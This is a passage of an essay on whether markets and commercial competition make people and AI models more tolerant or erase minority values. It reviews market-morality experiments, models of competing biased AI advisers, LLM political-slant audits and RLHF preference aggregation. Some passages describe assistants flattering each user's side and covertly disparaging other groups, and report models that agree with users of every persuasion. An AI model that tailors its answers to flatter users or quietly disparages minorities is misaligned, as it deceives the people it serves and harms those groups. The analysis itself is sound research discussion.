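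There are also signs that markets make people's opinions more alike. The effect on votes seemed larger among people who had not recently traded shares, and it made them vote more like experienced investors. The Israeli investors also became more inclined to say that poor people should take care of themselves. In a related British experiment by Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo, published in 2021, investing moved participants to the right on merit, personal responsibility and equality, according to PoliSciData, a teaching site for political science. Taking part in markets evidently moves people toward some particular opinions, whatever its effect on tolerance.

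### Whom do investors learn to trust?

The Israeli experiment also included a standard survey question on whether "most people can be trusted". In the group that received no shares, 23.8 per cent said yes. Jha, Shayo and Weiss estimate in *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (2025) that the offer of shares raised this figure by about 6 percentage points. Trust rose even among people whose shares fell, although the researchers had expected the effect to depend on making money. The increase was almost four times as large among supporters of left- and right-wing parties as among centrists, but that difference could be due to chance.

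Trust in "most people" would be good evidence of tolerance if respondents took the phrase to include people of other faiths and nations, but they may not. In the late 1990s, 50.4 per cent of respondents in mainland China said most people could be trusted, compared with 36.9 per cent in Taiwan. But when a later round of the same survey asked about particular groups, only 8.8 per cent of mainland Chinese said they trusted people of another nationality, compared with 41.6 per cent of Taiwanese. Cohen (2020), in *Generalized trust in Taiwan and (as evidence for) Hirschman's doux commerce thesis*, cites research concluding that people in mainland China take "most people" to mean their own circle.

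Cohen attributes Taiwan's greater trust in outsiders to its export trade. In the 1970s and 1980s, small and medium-sized firms made at least two thirds of Taiwan's exports, which gave many ordinary people the chance to have good experiences with foreigners. In South Korea, where trust in outsiders is lower, such firms made only about a quarter of exports in the early 1980s. This explanation is plausible and does concern tolerance, but comparing a handful of countries can't establish it, because Taiwan differs from its neighbours in many other ways.

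### Did the market kill the mouse?

The best-known evidence against markets is *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), a laboratory experiment in Bonn in which people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took €10 and let the mouse die. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 26 of 36 sellers (72 per cent) were willing to accept €10 or less.

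But the people who decided alone did so only once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner or let the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less for themselves.

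| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides for both | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

The small differences between the rows could easily be due to chance, but the differences between the columns could not. Bartling and colleagues conclude that repetition, not the market, caused the drop in moral standards.

Even that drop partly reflects how people were counted, because the ten-round figures include anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of accepting in each round has a 65 per cent chance of accepting at least once in ten rounds. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the figure was 57 per cent both with and without bargaining, still well above 41 per cent. The share willing to take the money stayed roughly level from round to round, so the participants did not become steadily more callous.

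Falk and Szech also ran a market with many traders, where "prices for life deteriorate tremendously", according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013). But a falling price doesn't show that people care less. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) found that in experimental markets that harmed third parties, moral behaviour reduced the number of trades, while prices depended mostly on how the market was set up. For example, if four of ten sellers refuse on principle to sell, the other six can still undercut one another until the price is very low, even though the four still object as much as before.

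Bartling and colleagues answer one argument against markets, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown markets to be harmless. Their ten-round market matched strangers afresh each round, which left out the reputation that Ricard thought made merchants behave well. Both experiments measure generosity, through what people will give up to spare a third party from harm. Neither tests tolerance, because no participant has to put up with a belief they dislike.

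### Forty-five ways to ask about competition

A single experiment can mislead because of its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to 45 of the designs.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from a competitive condition would behave worse than one from a control condition about 52 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no effect. The results varied much more between designs than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would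 improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

So anyone who cites a single experiment as proof that competition corrupts people, or improves them, is relying heavily on one team's design choices. We also learn little about tolerance from the 45 designs, because 23 measured cheating or deception and 18 measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. Commerce also involves more than competition, since a buyer and a seller need each other in a way that two people competing for one prize don't.

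### Fairness to strangers across societies

A short laboratory experiment can't show how a lifetime of buying and selling affects people. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) compared 15 populations with very different economies. It measured market integration by the share of calories people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. In one of the study's games, a player receives some money and decides how much to give an anonymous person. Players in more market-integrated populations gave fairer shares. So did followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam, though not in every game. The finding on religion counts against the view that commerce encourages fairness and missions undermine it.

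Migration by people who are already fair is unlikely to explain why market integration goes with fairer treatment of strangers. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review, cites research that found the same pattern in 57 Ethiopian communities whose members are tied to their land by custom. However, the anonymous person in Henrich's games normally came from the player's own community, so a player could share generously and still despise people from other villages.

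Benjamin Enke's *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023) used the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups, according to *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*. Groups that traded more had folklore with more trust, more helpfulness and more moral rules that apply to everyone, not only to one's own people. In Greenland, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) compared villagers who took part in the market economy with neighbours who mostly did not. The market participants treated anonymous people more honestly and distinguished less between their own village and outsiders.

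Universal values should help protect a minority from its neighbours, though they can also displace local moralities, as Gellner argued. Neither study can establish whether markets cause the change, since trading groups may differ in other ways. Similar evidence also points the other way. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* found that students' empathy fell as China's economy became more market-based, but much else changed in China over the same period.

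### Changing a trader and choosing a product

All these studies concern people who take part in markets. An Israeli investor, for example, followed his shares and came to see the conflict differently. An AI model has no savings to lose, and the developer loses the money when a customer cancels a subscription. The developer also controls the training that gives the model its values, so even if trade makes people more tolerant, selling an AI may not make the AI more tolerant.

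Markets can also change which products exist without changing anyone's character. Suppose two assistants are on sale, and one lectures Muslim users about their religion. If enough users leave, its maker will retrain or withdraw it. The assistants on sale will then be more polite to Muslims, though no assistant has learned anything from trading with them. The developer's incentive to keep its customers is the part of the merchant's case that carries over directly to AI.

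The developer's staff do take part in markets, and some of them write the value documents. Trade could therefore affect a model indirectly, by changing the people who decide how it should behave. None of these experiments tested that, and a shift of a few points in an Israeli election is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

The difference matters most when incentives change. The Israeli investors still leaned towards the peace parties a year later, long after they had cashed in their shares. A model also keeps its trained values for a while, but its developer can replace them in the next version. If the highest-paying customers come to want an assistant that takes their side, the model's years of serving everyone politely give the developer no commercial reason to refuse.

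## Why might selling to everyone make an AI serve many values?

The modern case for commercial AI relies on competition and regulation, not on trade improving anyone's character. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that companies mostly give people what they want, because those that refuse lose business to others that don't. Regulators also constrain them. Both pressures already affect today's models, and he sees no reason for them to stop as AI becomes more capable. He therefore expects customers and regulation to shape the values of future AI much more than developers' ideals do.

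Barnett was responding to people who expect one team to build the first AI with general human abilities and give it the team's own values. If they are right, the founders' morals matter enormously. Barnett instead expects a long series of products that gradually become more general, with no single first system. A founder who wanted to spread their values across the world would have to do it through products people were willing to buy. If Barnett is right, people who hope to influence AI's values have more reason to focus on markets and law than on the character of particular executives.

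He assumes that developers can get a model to behave as they intend, because otherwise neither customers nor founders would get what they asked for. He also assumes that customers can go elsewhere, though he concedes that the high cost of training favours a few large firms and that a government might take over the whole business. His conclusion is about who shapes AI's values, not how varied those values will be. A firm that follows its customers will serve many outlooks only if its customers hold many outlooks and each is worth serving. Regulation could even reduce that variety, since a law can require every assistant to favour the same outlook.

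Software makes it cheap to serve each outlook. The preacher in the hypothetical town of ten faiths had to give everybody the same sermon, so he lost most of the town if he took a side. An assistant can give every household a different reply. If it privately flattered each household's own faith and abused the other nine, it could win 800 of the 1,000 households, compared with 600 for a mild preacher. Its maker would be selling to everyone without the mildness that Ricard expected of a merchant with a mixed clientele. So the case for selling to everyone depends on what customers reward and how providers compete, as well as on the size of the market.

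### Agents that bargain for their users

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes using personalised AI to settle conflicts between people who want different things. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an agent that learns what its user cares about and negotiates with other people's agents. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people who get in each other's way could strike deals that leave both sides better off. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Agents could do this work in seconds. A delivery truck's agent might pay to use a street where a child has asthma, or find it cheaper to take another route.

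This could help with the parts of a way of life that no family can buy alone. The religious school described earlier closed because it was short by ten pupils, or $100,000 a year. Perhaps 200 households in the community, including some whose children went elsewhere, would each have given $500 to keep it open. But nobody knew that, and each household might have feared being the only one to pay. Their agents could ask all of them at once and collect the money only if the pledges covered the shortfall.

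But the result of a bargain depends on who starts with which rights, as Krier acknowledges. Suppose 50 households on a street keep a weekly holy day and want no traffic that day. They can afford to pay $4 each for quiet, or $200 in all, but if they already had a right to quiet, they would want $20 each, or $1,000, to give it up. Drivers value using the road at $500. If the drivers start with the right to use it, the households can't buy them out. The households keep their quiet if they start with the right to it, because the drivers won't pay $1,000. The agents bargain equally well in both cases, but the custom survives only if the law gives the households the right to begin with.

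Krier wants courts and democratic politics to set these starting rights. He would settle some matters, such as a neighbourhood's character, by equal votes instead of money, and would give poor people public credits to pay for their agents. The law would limit what any agent may do, the provider's terms would apply within those limits, and the user's values would decide the rest. He expects competition to keep providers loyal because users will be able to switch with almost no difficulty. That seems optimistic for a product whose value comes from years of studying its user.

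He also accepts that nobody should bargain over a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Many believers would say the same about their obligations to God, and might find an offer of money for their holy day insulting. One reader of the essay objected that some friction is useful because the effort people make to overcome it shows what they really want. A congregation that spends months campaigning for a quiet Saturday proves its commitment and probably strengthens it. It would lose that opportunity if software arranged the quiet Saturday before anyone had to ask.

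### When biased advisers compete

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can make assistants serve their users even when every provider is biased, provided the biases differ in the right way.

In their game, providers know things that the user doesn't, and each provider cares about what she does. Every provider first commits to an assistant, much as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user studies the assistants and, in the version easiest to describe, picks the one that will help her most. She talks to it and then acts. The game is in equilibrium when no provider could do better by changing its assistant while the others kept theirs.

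Write *u* for the user's benefit, which depends on her action and on the facts, and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on for the providers' benefits from that same action. The market alignment condition holds if there are weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative and together adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*

is never further than ε from *u*, whatever she does and whatever the facts are. The guarantee is that in every equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider could have given her, minus 2ε. Benefits run from 0 to 1, so with an ε of 0.05 she loses at most 0.1.

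The easiest case has two providers with opposite biases, whose interests are *u* + *b* and *u* − *b*. Their average is exactly *u*, so ε is zero. Collina and colleagues give the example of medical assistants sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose six of a doctor's ten patients need drug A and four need drug B. She can't tell which patients need which drug, and without advice she would give everyone A. She scores a point for each patient who gets the right drug. The maker of A scores the same points, plus one whenever she prescribes A and minus one whenever she prescribes B. The maker of B has the opposite bias. The last column of the table is for a distributor of drug A, whose bias is twice as strong as the maker's.

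| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor (*u*) | Maker of A (*u* + *b*) | Maker of B (*u* − *b*) | Distributor of A (*u* + 2*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 6 | 16 | −4 | 26 |
| The right drug for each patient | 10 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| B for everyone | 4 | −6 | 14 | −16 |

The maker of A would be happy for the doctor to prescribe A to everyone. That would leave the maker of B with a score of −4, but it could score 8 by releasing an honest assistant, which the doctor would choose. The maker of A couldn't win her back, because no other assistant could do better for her than one that gets all ten patients right. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The two makers' scores always add up to twice the doctor's, so whenever she is doing worse than she could, honest advice would raise the total, and at least one maker would gain by offering it.

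If the distributor of A replaces the maker of B, both providers prefer A for everyone to honest advice, by 16 to 12 and by 26 to 14. Neither has a reason to be honest, so the doctor stays at six. The guarantee no longer holds because any non-negative mix of *u* + *b* and *u* + 2*b* contains some *b*, so no choice of weights gives *u*. Adding a third and fourth seller of drug A wouldn't restore it.

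So the market result needs providers that differ, and they could differ in their missions. A Catholic assistant and a secular one, or a conservative one and a progressive one, might restrain each other as the two drug makers do. The theorem fits providers with missions better than commercial ones, because it assumes that providers earn nothing from being chosen and care only about what the user does. In this they are more like Smith's many sects than Barnett's firms.

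Suppose both providers favour drug A, but the doctor now pays a subscription fee to whichever one she uses, and each provider values the fee at more than three points. The provider she isn't using can win the fee by recommending the right drug for one more patient than its rival. The maker of A would lose one point by doing this and the distributor would lose three, but either would gain more from the fee. The rival can respond in the same way, and neither can improve on the other's offer once all ten patients get the right drug. Ordinary commerce can therefore correct a bias that every provider shares, if the fee is worth more than the bias and the customer can tell which advice is better. A doctor can see which patients recover, but a parent who asks how to raise a child in the faith has no such test, at least for many years.

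Hearing from both sides isn't enough if the advisers ignore each other. In an example from the paper, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge with no information will convict everyone. A prosecutor who takes no account of the defence therefore tells her nothing. A defence lawyer who takes no account of the prosecutor makes half of the guilty look innocent, and the judge acquits them along with the innocent. She decides a third of the cases wrongly, the same share as if she had heard from neither side.

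Collina and colleagues also used American opinion surveys to test whether variety helps. A weighted mix of nine language models' answers matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models. The result is encouraging, but a model's survey answers are a rough guide to what its maker wants users to do. The theory also makes the demanding assumption that the user understands every assistant on offer, uses each one in the best possible way and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her.

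### Many users with different values

The game has only one user, so it can't show whether a market serves people who disagree with one another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users and examines whether it matters that providers can treat them differently.

Whether a provider can tell its users apart matters a great deal. Suppose two religious movements each run an assistant, and the same practical guidance would help the members of both. Each movement gains one point if its own members get that guidance, and three points if the other movement's members get nothing useful and give up. If each movement has to offer the same assistant to everybody, giving helpful guidance gains it one point but loses it three, so both offer useless assistants. If users have accounts, each movement can help its own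 members and give everyone else nothing useful. Every user then has one provider with a reason to help her, even though neither movement has become more tolerant.

The general condition for personalised assistants is that each provider's interests split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are roughly a non-negative mix of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider. The condition is stronger for anonymous assistants, which in the paper include open-weight models. Each provider's interests must themselves be a non-negative mix of the users' interests, so that no provider gains when a user does badly. Even then, one new user whom a provider wants to keep ignorant can remove the guarantee for everyone else, whereas existing users of personalised assistants would keep theirs.

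The guarantee has a gap that could matter to minorities. It compares each user's outcome with what an aligned provider could achieve using only information that all the relevant providers have. If only one of those providers knows a small faith's rulings well, the guarantee may not cover advice that depends on those rulings.

Collina and colleagues tested these conditions too, using demographic groups' survey answers to represent users and language models to represent providers. Under the stronger condition, religious groups needed four or five models before coverage stabilized, while most other demographic groupings needed two or three. Mormons and Jews relied heavily on particular models. The researchers conclude that "provider diversity, not universality" drives the guarantees. If these results carry over to real markets, a small faith could lose a lot when one developer closes or changes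 direction, even if most customers hardly notice.

Both papers also take users' values as given. They can show that an assistant serves a parent by giving her the help she wants, but not whether it slowly changes what she wants. They therefore provide no evidence about whether people's outlooks stay distinct.

### Do today's models lean in different directions?

If every large developer's model leans the same way, competition may add little diversity of values, much as a second seller of the same drug adds no new treatment. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgements of their slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).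 Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users saw almost all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Other measurements show more variety. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) identified models with opposing views for an experiment on persuasion. On gun control, Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were among the conservative-leaning models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the liberal-leaning ones. On immigration, the conservative side included a Chinese model, GLM 5 Turbo. The same research found two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, substantially more neutral than five alternatives. The other study placed OpenAI at the slanted end, but the two studies used different models and measured slant differently, which may explain the conflicting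 results.

The biases therefore seem to differ on some issues and coincide on others, and the theorem offers most protection where they differ. A developer with a strong mission could widen the range of biases, but the mission would be its owner's. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, says rival models might compete to offer informed political views, or might give us a "billionaire-controlled media ecosystem".

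### Do buyers reward even-handedness?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. People saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Hall as saying that firms could make models "more broadly trusted" by measuring users' perceptions and adjusting to them. This is some evidence of demand for neutrality, but people's stated interest in using a model is a weak guide to whether they will pay for it.

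In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a better idea of what a seller gives up by being balanced. They collected real questions from Reddit about 20 issues that divide Americans, and had 7,434 people rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. GPT 5.4 wrote some answers from one side's point of view, and others with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column and last row are calculated from the study's averages, for an evenly divided public.

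| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Whichever side the reader is on | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

A company that has to give everyone the same answer does best with a balanced one, though much as with the preachers, this depends on the mix of customers. Once about 78 per cent of them are on one side, a one-sided answer earns more approval than a balanced one, and the minority's displeasure is no longer enough to keep the answer balanced. A company that knows which side each customer is on does best by giving each of them an answer they agree with.

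The advantage of agreeing with people is fairly small, however. Balanced answers lost less than 10 per cent of approval on average, and were rated almost as fair as answers from people's own side. A company might easily accept that loss to avoid a scandal. The loss was larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police funding. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

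If balanced answers sell, it is odd that developers haven't made their models more balanced. Stray and colleagues found that the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's pleased both groups about equally, but neither very much. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, an average of 0.66, and OpenAI could have raised that average just by instructing the model to give both sides. Perhaps the gain is too small to matter, since most people probably don't choose an assistant for its views on abortion. If so, customers influence a model's politics less than Barnett's argument suggests, and the developer has more freedom to follow its own ideals.

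### How developers test themselves

Developers at least say they want to be even-handed, and they give a broadly commercial reason. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", because people will use it to explore ideas only if they trust it. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts with political slants of different kinds and strengths. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, its models stayed near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias usually took the form of personal opinions, lopsided coverage or inflammatory language. GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier models.

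Anthropic's test, also published in late 2025, gives a model pairs of prompts that request opposing positions and checks whether both get the same quality of help. Claude grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes scored a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This difference matters for minorities, who can get a polite reply that doesn't help them.

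Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for using vague definitions and undisclosed methods, and for including only two sides, American liberals and conservatives. They also note that in July 2025 the White House began requiring government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Some of the interest in neutrality may therefore come from one very large customer, the US government, and a later administration could ask for something else.

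Neither company's test follows a conversation in which the model gradually learns who the user is. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 such conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems could adapt to the user, and did so on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they differed from one another on abortion. GPT agreed with users of every persuasion, as the last row of the table would predict for a company seeking approval. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't simply agree with them. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals a centrist answer.

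When a customer openly asks for one side of an argument, AI models usually provide it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election. When the request took a side, each model mostly wrote for that side on at least 97 per cent of the issues. When the request was neutral, GPT's answers were mostly neutral on 77 of the issues. Five of the six models held firm on climate change and Nazism with every user, so commercial pressure evidently leaves room for several policies.

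A company can also change its policy without telling its customers. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion but still agreed with conservatives. Its average position had barely changed, so a test that reported only an average would not have shown the difference.

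## Does training for broad appeal keep minority values or average them away?

A company that gives every customer the same answer has to choose that answer, and developers usually do this through preference training. The people who judge the replies seldom all agree, and what happens to minority views depends on details of the training method that few customers hear about.

### How 70 judges outvote 30

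Suppose a user writes that her father has died, and the developer shows 100 judges two possible replies. Reply A offers secular comfort and reply B speaks of God. Seventy judges prefer A and 30 prefer B.

In the usual method, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judges' choices by giving each reply a score. If the scores are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

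*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

A 70–30 split therefore gives A a lead of ln(70/30), about 0.85, while a 51–49 split would give it only 0.04. At this stage, the scores still reflect how much the judges disagreed.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn the highest average score. Each reply B lowers that average, so the assistant scores highest by giving everybody A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the same thing would happen if only 51 of the 100 judges preferred A.

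In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. If the penalty has weight β, training multiplies the odds of A against B by (70/30) to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the assistant gives reply A, assuming training works perfectly.

| Share of A before training | Share of A after, strong penalty (β = 1) | Share of A after, weak penalty (β = 0.2) |
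|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.8% |

Only the 70 per cent in the middle row matches the judges. A strong penalty preserves the model's existing bias. With a weak penalty, the minority's reply nearly disappears if the model started out even or leaning towards A. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case of this "preference collapse". Their alternative penalty rewards variety and brought two small models 29 and 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences.

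But matching the judges may not be in a company's interest. If its users divide as the judges did, an assistant that always gives A satisfies 70 users in 100. One that picks at random, giving A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, satisfies only 58 (70 per cent of the 70, plus 30 per cent of the 30). It still gives reply B sometimes, but 21 religious users get secular comfort and 21 secular users get a reply about God. An assistant that adapts to each user could satisfy all 100, but it has to guess correctly more than 70 per cent of the time to do better than always giving A. A firm that wants satisfied customers would therefore choose the adaptive assistant if it can tell its users apart, and otherwise the one that ignores the minority.

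Protecting the minority within a single model satisfies even fewer users. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) finds that a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences badly, and proposes training for the group the model serves worst. In this example, that would mean giving each reply half the time, which would satisfy 50 users in 100.

Developers often discard disagreement among judges before training begins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems replace the judges' votes with the majority's choice, so a 51–49 split looks the same as a 99–1 split. They also prove that when developers keep the full votes, the reward model under ideal conditions ranks replies as a Borda count would, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

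The Borda count favours replies that few people dislike. Suppose 40 judges like a Christian reply best, 35 like a firmly secular one best, and both groups put a vague reply about healing taking time second. The other 25 like the vague reply best and the Christian one second. The vague reply beats the Christian one by 60 to 40 and the secular one by 65 to 35, so it gets the highest score although only a quarter of the judges liked it best. The balanced political answers that Stray and colleagues tested at least set out both sides, whereas a vague answer can win by leaving both out.

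Most people are also in a minority on something. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers users who differ on formality, detail and style at once. If opinion divides 60–40 on each of three unrelated matters, only about 22 per cent of people are in the majority on all three, and about 6 per cent are in the minority on all three. A model trained on average preferences suits that 6 per cent badly on all three matters.

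Some of the disagreement may not be worth preserving. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that judges sometimes pick a reply without a stable preference, and that researchers don't yet have a good way to distinguish these choices from real preferences. Thirty votes for a religious reply probably mean more than thirty for a longer list of restaurants, but the reward model treats them alike.

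### Replies the judges never see

All this assumes that the religious reply was on offer, but Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired replies in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how narrow the choice is.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as travel advice and help with writing, and prepared replies expressing different values. About 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each picked their favourite replies to 20 of the requests. The main analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.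 The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on both scales.

People in every country were spread widely around the middle. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security. The 41 per cent figure probably makes the mismatch look somewhat worse than it is, because people chose among replies that the researchers had written to differ, while the models could write anything. The main analysis also left out every case in which a person preferred an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model, which was one of the four options.

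The more useful finding is that judges often have no traditional reply to choose. If every reply offers secular comfort, even 100 devout judges can't teach the model to speak of God. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 per cent.

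Zhang and colleagues then tried to train two Llama models towards each end of both scales. With ordinary samples, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied replies, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can learn minority values from suitably varied replies, but it doesn't show that a religious user would be happy with what the model learned, because the same GPT-4o judge picked the preferred replies and scored the results. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people.

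So the models could already write traditional replies but rarely did so by default, and one extra sentence of instruction made a large difference.

### How alike are the models?

If every model makes the same choices by default, a user gains little by switching. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 leading models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, collecting 50 replies to each request from each model. The study converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

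These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's replies would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one question will be more alike than that. They found that replies to the same request scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implied.

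Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80 per cent of the replies compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows how often people today would make it. The researchers tried to find out by paying people online, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Asking the models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet spread the replies more widely, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

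Another of Jiang and colleagues' results bears more directly on minority values than the shortage of metaphors does. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred replies and compared these ratings with reward models' scores. The scores tracked the average human rating much less well where the raters disagreed, so reward models are least reliable on the questions where a minority has most to lose.

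### Do people who use AI become more alike?

Similar models would matter less if users kept their own ideas and used AI only for polish. In a randomised trial, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with heavy AI use resembled each other and differed from the more varied essays people wrote without it. People who only asked for advice, or used the AI like a search engine, wrote essays much closer to unaided ones. Heavy and light users probably differed to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet reported being no less satisfied. This weakens the case for relying on customers to correct the problem, because a company that looks at satisfaction would not notice it.

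Results from other studies differ on how general the effect is. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a computing conference, cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model trained to follow instructions made different people's argumentative essays more alike. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave some students access to AI and found plenty of AI-written text in their essays but no increase in similarity. When the students wrote again a week later without AI, their essays no longer showed traces of AI text.

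How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions. AI help improved the essays and made them more alike in some respects, but increased the variation in how many-sided they were. With more specific instructions, the same model also increased variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. But a score for many-sidedness doesn't measure whether the essays all considered the same sides. If every student presents the same three views of euthanasia, the class as a whole may cover fewer views than before, even though each essay covers more.

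The evidence on opinions is thinner. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI help steered users towards views favoured in the model's output, and others in which it moved culturally distinct writing towards the styles most strongly represented in the model. The second finding is closer to the test of distinctness because it concerns differences between groups. But a person may accept a suggested sentence without changing her mind, and nobody has followed whole communities long enough to see whether their convictions converge.

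### How many customers does a minority need?

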